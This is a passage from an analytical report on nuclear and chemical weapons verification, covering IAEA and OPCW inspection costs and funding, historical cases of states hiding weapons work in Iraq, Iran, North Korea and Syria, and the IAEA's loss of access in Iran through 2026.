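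The IAEA can make this saving only state by state, because it must conclude that all nuclear material in a state is in peaceful use before it can apply integrated safeguards there. In 2024, it reached that conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. For another 61 states that had accepted an additional protocol, it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities, so it could conclude only that their declared material was in peaceful use. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states with a full safeguards agreement but no protocol.

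The IAEA concentrates on a few declared plants only after it has looked for undeclared ones. The agency also has to pay for that search, including analysts, satellite images and visits to unlisted places, and a count of inspector-days at declared sites leaves these costs out. A regime that copied the short list of plants without the search would look cheaper than the IAEA's really is.

### What it costs to inspect one site

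The OPCW budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026, about 40% of its total budget of €82.9 million. Dividing the €33.2 million by the 3,530 inspector-days of 2024, which include work on old and abandoned chemical weapons and the non-routine missions, gives about €9,400 per inspector-day. This rate covers much more than an inspector's salary and flight, because the verification budget also funds work between inspections, such as handling declarations.

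At that rate, a Schedule 1 visit costs about €196,000 and a visit to an ordinary plant about €78,000. Spread over every site on the list, including those that nobody visits in a given year, the costs come out like this:

| Kind of site | Inspector-days per site per year | Rough yearly cost per site |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chemical plant | 0.26 | €2,400 |
| Schedule 2 site | 3.3 | €31,000 |
| Schedule 1 facility | 8.2 | €77,000 |
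| Large enrichment plant, monthly visits | about 100 | €0.9 million |
| Large reprocessing plant, one inspector always present | about 1,100 | €10 million |

The two nuclear rows are much less certain than the others. They are based on the assumed visit lengths above and the OPCW's rate, though inspectors who stay at one plant for weeks should spend less on travel. They also leave out the cost of building and maintaining special equipment, such as the safeguards laboratory, tank sensors and cameras at Rokkasho.

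Adding an inspection to an existing system seems to cost much less than the average inspection. From 2026 to 2027, the OPCW's verification budget rises by €963,000 and the number of industrial inspections by 31. Even if the extra inspections accounted for the whole increase, they would cost about €31,000 each, less than half the €78,000 average for an ordinary plant. Most of the money apparently goes to maintaining a trained inspectorate, however many inspections it does. A new agency with only 20 sites would still have to pay for one, so its cost per site could be high even if each visit were cheap.

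The IAEA's verification work costs about five times as much as the OPCW's. The agency spent €164.4 million on it from the regular budget in 2024, about 40% of its operating spending, according to *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). That is about €126,000 for each of 1,300 sites, or about €55,000 for each of 3,000 field activities. Neither average is a good guide to the cost of verifying an enrichment plant, since many of the sites hold little nuclear material and need few visits.

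The IAEA's safeguards workload is growing, though at an uneven pace. Massimo Aparo, the head of its safeguards department, expects the workload to "only keep growing" as more countries turn to nuclear power. Regular spending on verification rose by 1.6% between 2023 and 2024.

Monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gives an idea of what intense inspection of one country costs. In August 2015, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, estimated that it would cost €9.2 million a year on top of the safeguards that already applied in Iran. That is about €440,000 for each of the 21 Iranian facilities on the IAEA's 2019 list, more than three times the average the agency spent on a site in 2024. The actual cost per facility was somewhat lower, because part of the money paid for checks elsewhere, such as at workshops that made centrifuge parts.

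Agency budgets also exclude operators' spending. The clean-up of the Tokai fuel plant in the 1990s cost its operator $100 million. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is more than the OPCW's entire 2026 budget of about $91 million. Much of the work might have been necessary eventually, but a plant designed without inspection in mind can be very expensive to fix.

### Who pays

OPCW members fund industrial inspections through yearly contributions set by an agreed scale, rather than paying for each inspection on their territory. These contributions cover €80.0 million of the 2026 budget, or 96%. The state responsible for chemical weapons, or for the plants that made them, does reimburse the OPCW for verification, but this brings in only about €248,000 in 2026, now that states have destroyed their declared stockpiles.

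The arrangement removes a financial incentive for governments to declare fewer plants. It also makes countries with no chemical industry help pay for inspections in countries that have one.

The IAEA's regular budget works in much the same way. The agency's members owed €423.3 million in contributions for 2024, and governments gave another €258.6 million voluntarily, mostly for purposes other than safeguards, such as technical aid to poorer countries. The IAEA relied at first on voluntary contributions to pay for the new work that the Iran deal created at short notice.

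Both agencies depend on governments paying on time. The IAEA collected 97% of its 2024 contributions by the end of that year, although members still owed €48.8 million across all years. The OPCW is in much more financial trouble. In November 2025, 32 of its members were behind on payments. A year later, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution.

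The Russian state news agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) puts the gap at about €20 million. That is 60% of the verification budget and more than twice the €8–9 million the OPCW tries to keep in reserve for late payments.

The OPCW's new director general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November 2026 that she had ordered every branch to pause operational work from 1 December if the money did not arrive. The pause could stop the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. She also wants to use the pause to re-examine the plans for 2027, when the OPCW was due to return to 241 inspections.

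## Where have states cheated: at declared sites or somewhere else?

Most of the known cheating happened at places that governments had not declared, while inspectors spend most of their time at declared ones. The undeclared places were sometimes very close to declared ones. Iraq did secret enrichment research on the same site as reactors that inspectors visited, and North Korea put a secret centrifuge hall inside its best-known nuclear complex.

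| Case | What the state hid | Was it near a declared site? | How it came to light | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Uranium enrichment | The research was, but the main plant was not | Inspections after a lost war, helped by a defector | About 9 years |
| Iran, 2002 | Centrifuge plant at Natanz | No | An exile group's press conference | About 17 years from the first purchases |
| Iran, 2009 | Centrifuge plant at Fordow | No | Western intelligence | At least 2 years |
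| North Korea, 2010 | Centrifuge hall at Yongbyon | Yes, in the same complex | The government showed it to visitors | Up to 19 months for the hall |
| Iran, 2023 | A change to declared centrifuges | It was at a declared plant | Unannounced inspection and swipe samples | Days or weeks |
| Syria, 2013–2026 | Munitions, chemicals and production sites | Mostly unknown | A change of government | More than 12 years |
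| Novichok poisonings, 2018 | The place where someone made the agent | Unknown | People fell ill | Still unknown |

### Iraq: secret work beside the inspected reactors

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year to check the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors, and they found it in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was developing its own enrichment technology, work it began soon after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981.

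Iraq's main enrichment method used large electromagnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve, so a collector can catch them separately. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it because it used so much electricity. Few analysts expected another country to revive it.

Iraq did some of the research at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. It built the full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second one further north.

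After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. A defector described the magnets Iraq was using to enrich uranium, and in June inspectors tracked some of them to a military site at Fallujah. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed trucks taking the equipment away. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July.

Iraq also planned to cheat with declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA inspection, hoping to have a bomb within months. Inspectors found the fuel intact that November, but their visits were about six months apart, so Iraq might have been able to take the fuel and process much of it before the next visit. The Gulf War stopped the work, and Iraq did not disclose the plan until 1995.

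### Iran: Natanz and Fordow

Iran tested centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, which it had not declared as a nuclear site. Its enrichment programme began with foreign equipment. Voûte and Lincy report in *Beyond the IR-1* (2021) that Iran acquired about 2,000 centrifuge components and some sub-assemblies between 1985 and 2002, partly from the Khan network.

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2026) notes that only some of the group's information later proved accurate. When the IAEA visited Natanz in February 2003, Iran had already installed more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant.

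Iran argued that it did not yet have to report the plant, because its older arrangement with the IAEA required design information only 180 days before uranium arrived. But Iran had also secretly imported uranium and used some of it to test centrifuges at Kalaye, which clearly broke its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, just over three years after the press conference.

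Inspectors were regularly visiting Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz when Iran built its next one inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the new plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence. American officials said that their intelligence agencies had been following the project for years and that Iran wrote to the IAEA only after learning that the plant had been discovered.

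Iran said that construction had started in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images suggesting earlier work. Iran had also accepted a rule requiring it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. It withdrew its acceptance in 2007, but the IAEA did not recognise the withdrawal.

The size of the plant was suspicious too. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges. Voûte and Lincy estimate that Iran's first model, the IR-1, did about 0.8 separative work units a year, so 3,000 would have done about 2,400 a year. That is less than 2% of what a large power reactor needs, but almost half of what it takes to make a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium.

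### A counter-case: the particles at Fordow

Fordow later became a declared plant, and in 2023 inspectors caught an unreported change there. On an unannounced visit on 21 January, they saw that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. Swipe samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, while Iran had declared production of up to 60%.

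Iran blamed unintended fluctuations while it was adjusting the equipment. The IAEA later said this explanation was not inconsistent with the information it had, and that it had no further questions at that stage. Enrichment can briefly rise above the intended level when an operator changes how centrifuges are connected, and inspectors found no stock of 84% uranium. The particles therefore do not prove that Iran was trying to make weapons-grade material.

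The undeclared connection was a reporting failure whatever Iran intended, and inspectors noticed it during their inspection. The board had a report on the particles by the end of February. At Natanz, by contrast, the IAEA didn't know where to look until an exile group told it.

### North Korea: a false history and a finished hall

North Korea's first known deception involved a declared plant. In 1992, it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 g of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon indicated several operations over different years, all before inspections began, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared.

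American satellite photographs also showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have hidden the waste. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to visit them under its right to make "special inspections" of undeclared places. North Korea refused and announced the following month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In November 2010, North Korean officials showed a group of American visitors, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a modern centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, in a building that had once been part of a fuel factory. The officials said that the hall held 2,000 centrifuges and that construction had begun in April 2009, the month when North Korea expelled the inspectors monitoring the complex.

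Hecker doubted that North Korea could have built a working centrifuge hall from nothing so quickly. It had probably developed and tested its centrifuges somewhere else first. In 2002 the United States had accused it of having a secret enrichment programme, but no inspector had found one. Satellites could photograph the building but not the centrifuges under its roof.

### Syria: 12 years with an incomplete declaration

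Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus. The OPCW later verified the destruction of the chemicals removed from the country in 2014 and of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

The OPCW never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. By the end of 2024, Syria had submitted 20 amendments, which added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work with six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. OPCW experts had raised 26 issues since 2014 and had resolved only seven.

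The Syrian Scientific Studies and Research Centre's sites at Barzah and Jamrayah were among the most closely watched places. In 2016, the OPCW's executive council ordered inspections at each site twice a year, with sampling and full access to every room. By November 2024, inspectors had completed 11 of the roughly 16 rounds that schedule called for.

These inspections found clues but did not lead to the hidden weapons. In November 2018, inspectors at Barzah detected a Schedule 2 chemical from a family that includes nerve agent ingredients and breakdown products. Six years later, Syria had not adequately explained it. In 2022, inspectors noticed a chemical with both civilian and military uses, and Syria provided no new information about it.

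The situation changed when President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) compares the 26 locations that Syria had declared with more than 100 others that may have been involved but are not confirmed weapons sites. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 places in about 14 months and concluded that at least four may have been sites Syria should have declared. At that pace, visiting 100 places would take nearly six years.

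That month, inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. The bombs were the same type used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun (Sampson 2026, *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition*), and the rockets were the same type used in Ghouta.

Syria's new government had made the search possible. It told the UN Security Council that it had facilitated 32 OPCW visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Former weapons experts also gave interviews. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW seemed too quick to assign blame. But the inspectors examined the weapons themselves, so they did not have to rely on the word of a new government with an interest in blaming the old one.

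Syria then amended its declaration again, adding another production facility, two storage facilities, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents (Hammoud, 2026, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*). That brings the total to at least 21 amendments.

In August 2026, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, its first verified destruction of Syrian chemical weapons since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) and the state news agency. The search continued, and in early November inspectors identified suspected production or weapons equipment, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). The executive council had already restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog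 reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems delayed the OPCW's visit until January 2026. By then the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said someone had taken them to a scrapyard on 24 December and destroyed them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

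### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018, someone put a Novichok nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer became seriously ill. That summer, a man in nearby Amesbury found a perfume bottle containing the same agent, and the agent killed his partner, Dawn Sturgess.

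The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but its laboratories did not determine who had made it. Britain charged three men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies any involvement and says it finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2017.

Russia is not among the 24 states that an OPCW note lists as forecasting production at a Schedule 1 facility for 2026, but this is very weak evidence of cheating. A state would also be absent if it made none of these chemicals, or made only tiny amounts in exempt laboratories. According to the same note, Russia and Germany both reported on Schedule 1 transfers for 2024 but not on any Schedule 1 facility. A transfer could be just a few milligrams of a toxin for medical testing.

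A Schedule 1 inspection might not have helped in 2018 anyway, because Novichok agents were not yet on the list. The OPCW found that the chemical used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 was similar to the newly listed Novichok agents but was not itself on the list. Russia denied responsibility for that poisoning too.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned him with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's director general said that it is more toxic than the nerve agent VX and that the convention covers its use as a poison. Inspectors who visit only places that make listed chemicals would probably not find epibatidine.

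No government is publicly known to have made weapons at a declared Schedule 1 facility. Inspections may deter it, or a government that can make a few grams in an ordinary laboratory may have no reason to use a facility that inspectors visit.

### The Additional Protocol

The discovery in Iraq forced the IAEA to change how it worked. In 1992, the agency's board asked states to report new nuclear plants as soon as they decided to build them, instead of shortly before uranium arrived. The board also confirmed that the IAEA could demand special inspections at undeclared places. After North Korea refused one in 1993, the agency needed a less confrontational way to ask questions.

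The board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must report on many activities that do not involve nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts and some kinds of research. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Under that rule, Iraq would have had to declare its secret research buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about them.

Inspectors can ask to visit these places without accusing the state of anything. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there within two hours. They may also take environmental samples at other places to follow up on a question.

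The protocol helped reveal undeclared enrichment at one declared site. After accepting it in 2004, South Korea disclosed that scientists at a government nuclear research institute had secretly enriched about 0.2 g of uranium in 2000, a small part of it to 77%. The amount was tiny, but the IAEA had missed the experiments even though it had been inspecting nuclear material at the institute.

However, the protocol is voluntary, and none of the states in the three cases of secret enrichment plants was applying it when the plants came to light. Iran applied it only from late 2003 until early 2006, before Fordow was exposed. A clean record among states with a protocol is therefore hard to interpret. The protocol may deter secret plants, or governments planning one may refuse to accept it.

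### Satellites, spies and shopping lists

Inspectors rarely find a secret plant by visiting declared ones, so they need information from other sources. Researchers outside government can use commercial satellite images to look for tunnels, power lines and security fences. In December 2002, the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published images of Natanz, in Iran. The images confirmed a large construction project but could not show what was happening underground.

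Satellites are most useful once someone knows where to look. After Iran disclosed Fordow, the IAEA could check Iran's account of when construction began against old satellite images. North Korea's centrifuge hall was harder to spot because it was in an existing building.

National intelligence agencies have access to defectors, intercepted messages and better satellites than inspectorates use. Their information contributed to the discoveries in Iraq, North Korea and Iran. But governments may withhold this information to protect their sources, and it can be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA found that documents about an alleged Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were forgeries. It also found no evidence for American officials' claim that Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminium tubes for centrifuges. An inspectorate therefore needs to be able to check the intelligence it receives.

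Investigators can also track purchases. A centrifuge needs high-strength metal or carbon fibre, precise machine tools and electronics that control its speed. Voûte and Lincy describe a 2011 UN list of "choke point" items that Iran still could not make itself. Iran later learned to make more of its own equipment, and by 2021 Voûte and Lincy thought many of these items were probably no longer choke points. A state could also use its declared plant's supply chain to equip a secret plant.

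### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members use challenge inspections to examine undeclared sites. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must take the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of that arrival and let it inside within 108 hours. Before the team enters, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site, and the two sides can negotiate how to protect secrets.

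No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. One likely reason is that a request is a public accusation. The accusing government may have to reveal intelligence, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim that it has been cleared. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return.

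The small scale of modern chemical attacks raises the risk that an inspection will find nothing. To request an inspection in Russia after the Salisbury poisoning, Britain would have needed to name a particular site, and someone could have moved or destroyed a few grams of the agent before inspectors arrived. Britain instead invited the OPCW to take samples in Britain. After Alexei Navalny was poisoned in Russia, 45 states put formal questions to the Russian government in 2021 but did not ask for an inspection.

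OPCW staff cannot start a challenge inspection themselves. In March 2026, the director general said of alleged chemical attacks in Sudan that the staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and had not received a sufficiently substantiated request.

In 2014, the OPCW set up a team to question Syria about its declaration. In 2018, the convention's members authorised a second team to identify who had used chemical weapons there, but Assad's government denied it access. In January 2026, after working with the new government, the second team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016. Members have not given the OPCW general authority to identify attackers in other countries.

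### Does close inspection push cheating elsewhere?

Known cases are a poor test of the theory that states cheat away from declared sites because inspectors watch those sites. The cases seem to support the theory overall, but some do not fit it.

Inspections displace cheating only if a state had a declared site it could have misused and chose another place because inspectors were watching. Iraq and Iran had no declared enrichment plants when they began their secret ones, so inspections at such plants could not have driven them elsewhere. Syria's chemical weapons programme was decades old when the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Syria hid part of an existing arsenal rather than moving production away from inspectors.

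Fordow fits the theory better. Inspectors were already visiting Iran's declared enrichment plant at Natanz when Iran secretly built a smaller one at Fordow. But Iran said it wanted a protected backup in case someone bombed Natanz, which is plausible because Israel and the United States had openly discussed military action. Iran may have had both motives, since putting the plant inside a mountain would both hide it and protect it from bombs.

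North Korea installed the centrifuges at Yongbyon after expelling the inspectors, which is indirect evidence that their presence had made the building less attractive. It is unknown whether the inspectors had also caused North Korea to do its earlier work elsewhere.

States also hide weapon programmes when no inspections apply. Israel and Pakistan concealed the purposes of their respective plants, a reactor at Dimona and an enrichment plant at Kahuta, though neither had agreed to IAEA inspections there. Both had reason to fear foreign pressure or attack. The same fears probably explain some of the secrecy in Iraq and Iran.

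The list also leaves out violations that were never detected. Suppose that states commit 20 violations, 10 at declared sites and 10 elsewhere. If inspectors detect one in ten of the violations at declared sites and other sources expose half of those elsewhere, the public will know of one case at a declared site and five elsewhere. Five-sixths of the known violations would then have happened away from declared sites, compared with half of all violations.

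The same six cases could appear if inspections worked very well. Inspectors might deter all but one violation at declared sites and catch that one, while outsiders still expose five of the ten violations elsewhere. Counting known cases cannot distinguish these two situations.

At a large reprocessing plant, a diversion could also be smaller than the measurement error and so never be counted as a case of cheating. Secret plants may be easier to recognise as violations once found, because a state has no innocent reason to leave a centrifuge hall out of its declaration.

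Better evidence would come from comparing the same state before and after inspections became stricter, or similar states under different rules. Fordow is one suggestive case, but too few states have tried to build secret enrichment plants to allow a convincing comparison.

Even so, displacement is likely to become a bigger problem as secret plants get smaller. Making one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units. Doing that in a year would require about 6,700 IR-1 centrifuges, but only about 1,500 of Iran's IR-2m model if each does 3.5 units a year, the middle of the range that Voûte and Lincy report. If the newer IR-6 does 10 units a year, as Iran claims, about 540 would be enough. Voûte and Lincy warn that better machines make a "sneakout", or production at secret sites, easier to hide.

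Inspections at declared plants still make a secret plant harder to use. If Iran had fed Fordow with 3.5% enriched uranium from Natanz, the 3,000 centrifuges planned for Fordow could have produced more than one significant quantity a year, compared with less than half of one from natural uranium. But each significant quantity would have required about 900 kg of the Natanz uranium, and inspectors checking the cylinders at Natanz might have noticed it was missing. Without that uranium, Iran would have needed a secret supply of natural uranium and a plant to turn it into gas.

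Outsiders may also find a secret plant before it can operate. When IAEA inspectors first entered Fordow in October 2009, at least two years after construction began, Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges.

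## What happens when inspectors lose access to the few plants that matter?

In July 2015, less than six years after inspectors first entered Fordow, Iran agreed to limit enrichment and to let them follow its uranium from the mine to the centrifuge. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union offered relief from sanctions. By December 2026, the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran and could not say where the country's most highly enriched uranium was.

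### What the 2015 deal added

Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep only about 200 kg of it. Those limits were due to last 15 years, and some of the monitoring was due to last longer:

| What inspectors watched | How | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow | Access every day if they asked for it, online enrichment monitors, electronic seals | 15 years or longer |
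| Centrifuges in storage | Continuous monitoring, including seals and cameras | 15 years |
| The making of rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges | A full inventory, plus cameras on the machines that made them | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate, from mines or imports | Checks that all of it reached the declared conversion plant | 25 years |

Daily access was far more than the 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year that inspectors make to the centrifuge halls of a moderate-sized commercial plant. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared place, the deal set out a procedure for settling the dispute within 24 days. Critics thought this was long enough to clear out a small workshop, while supporters replied that uranium particles would still be there when inspectors arrived.

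The IAEA's work in Iran took hundreds of inspections and more than 1,000 person-days a year, including time spent assessing data, according to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf 2025). Rauf once headed verification and security policy at the agency.

### Why watch the workshops?

The rotor is the tube that spins inside a centrifuge. Every centrifuge needs one, and making it takes specialised machines. Iran had to declare those machines and give the IAEA an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors. Inspectors could then keep accounts for rotors much as they do for uranium:

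Rotors unaccounted for = opening stock + rotors made − rotors installed − rotors in store − rotors broken

Suppose a country starts with 1,000 spare rotors and makes 5,000 more. Inspectors count 4,900 newly installed in declared plants, 400 in storage and 200 broken, which leaves 500 missing. If those 500 were for Iran's IR-6 centrifuge and performed as well as Iran claims, a secret plant could use them to make almost one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium.

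Inspectors can count rotors exactly, so these accounts avoid the 1% measurement error that causes so much trouble at reprocessing plants. The weak point is breakage, because centrifuges often fail and a state could report good rotors as broken unless inspectors see the pieces. The accounts also start from an inventory that the state supplies.

Monitoring the centrifuge workshops helps with the main problem of inspecting only a few sites, which is that a country could build an undeclared plant. Inspectors at the workshops might notice that centrifuges are missing, even if they don't know where they went. Monitoring the mines does the same for uranium. To run a secret plant while the deal was in force, Iran would have needed hidden sources of both centrifuges and uranium.

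### How Iran cut back the monitoring, 2018–2022

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. About a year later, Iran began to break the limits, starting with the one on the size of its stockpile. Inspectors kept their access for more than a year and a half after that first breach, so they could measure and report each breach during that time.

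In December 2020, soon after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law to cut back inspections unless other governments eased sanctions. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring in the 2015 nuclear deal. It also stopped following the rule requiring it to report new plants as soon as it decides to build them. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they lost access to the centrifuge workshops.

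At first, cameras in the workshops kept recording. Iran withheld the recordings but said it would release them if sanctions ended, so the IAEA could still hope to fill the gap later. But in June 2021, an apparent act of sabotage damaged a workshop at Karaj, and inspectors later could not find the recordings from a camera destroyed there. A year later, the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared places, and Iran responded by removing 27 cameras.

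Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned at the time that within three or four weeks the agency might no longer be able to reconstruct what had happened. A government can later release recordings it has withheld, but inspectors cannot recover footage from a period when no cameras were running. Iran let the IAEA reinstall some cameras in 2023 but did not give it the footage.

By June 2025, inspectors had counted more than 20,000 centrifuges in Iran's declared plants, according to Rauf. They had not visited Iran's centrifuge workshops for more than four years, so they could not say how many others Iran had made.

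### June 2025: the bombing of the enrichment plants

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, its fourth. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

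American aircraft joined the attacks on 22 June, two days before they ended. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. The inspectors in Iran moved to a UN compound in Tehran, and the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all by the end of the month. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. At the end of July, the IAEA reminded Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue under the one-month goal.

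### The Cairo agreement and a partial return

Inspectors first returned in late August 2025, to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Rauf explains that Russia had insisted on checks during refuelling there to comply with its nuclear agreement with Iran. Bushehr is among the least worrying sites in the country because it can neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium.

On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how wider inspections would resume. It covered all declared facilities. Iran promised to report on the bombed plants and the uranium in them, but the agreement set no deadline for the report.

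Later that month, the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force at the initiative of Britain, France and Germany. Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA, but *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) found the details unclear. Iran still allowed ten inspections at undamaged facilities in October and November. It then ended the Cairo agreement after ten weeks, on 20 November, the day the board adopted a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

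By late February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 facilities that the bombing had missed, all except a power plant in the early stages of construction. Those 12 were more than half of Iran's 22 declared facilities, but they did not include any of the enrichment plants or the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Inspectors still did not know what had happened to the uranium they were worried about.

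### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Since then, the agency has reported visiting only Bushehr.

In June, the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Grossi expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites as a result, but that Iran said they could come only after a final deal. By 11 July, new strikes between the two countries were threatening the memorandum, and Iran was again refusing access, according to The New Arab's *Iran refuses to allow IAEA access to nuclear facilities* (2026).

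Iran's position had hardened by the end of the year. In November, Iran told the IAEA that even talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On 7 December, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorised talks (PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)).

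### What the IAEA can no longer establish

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium. On 13 June 2025, Iran had about 9,875 kg, nearly 50 times what the 2015 deal allowed. This included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that and estimated the rest, partly from the plants' operating records.

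The agency now cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, how enriched it is or where it is. It also cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is still making them. It has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium to weapons since the strikes, but it says it cannot verify that Iran hasn't done so.

The 60% uranium would be easy to hide. Rauf calculates that it could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across, and that a single lorry could carry them. Enriching a significant quantity from 60% to weapons-grade 90% takes less than 2% of the separative work needed to get there from natural uranium, so a secret plant could be very small.

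In February 2026, the IAEA reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but it could not tell what people were doing there. The agency asked to check the uranium in the tunnels, and Iran refused.

Iran has declared a fourth enrichment plant, but no inspector has ever seen it. The IAEA offered to begin by examining the design information in Tehran, without visiting the plant, but did not get that either. Diplomats told Reuters that they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reached the same view. Iran says the plant was attacked. In November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether the plant held any nuclear material.

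### Why continuity of knowledge is hard to rebuild

Inspectors know what a whole stockpile contains from old measurements, which they keep valid through seals, cameras and regular visits. If that monitoring is interrupted, the old measurement of a cylinder shows only what it held before the interruption.

Measuring again solves part of the problem. Suppose inspectors return to Iran and find 400 kg of the 60% enriched uranium. The missing 40.9 kg is about one significant quantity. It might have escaped as gas when a bomb hit a building, it might be under rubble, or Iran might have moved it to a secret plant. Weighing the 400 kg again would not help inspectors decide between these explanations.

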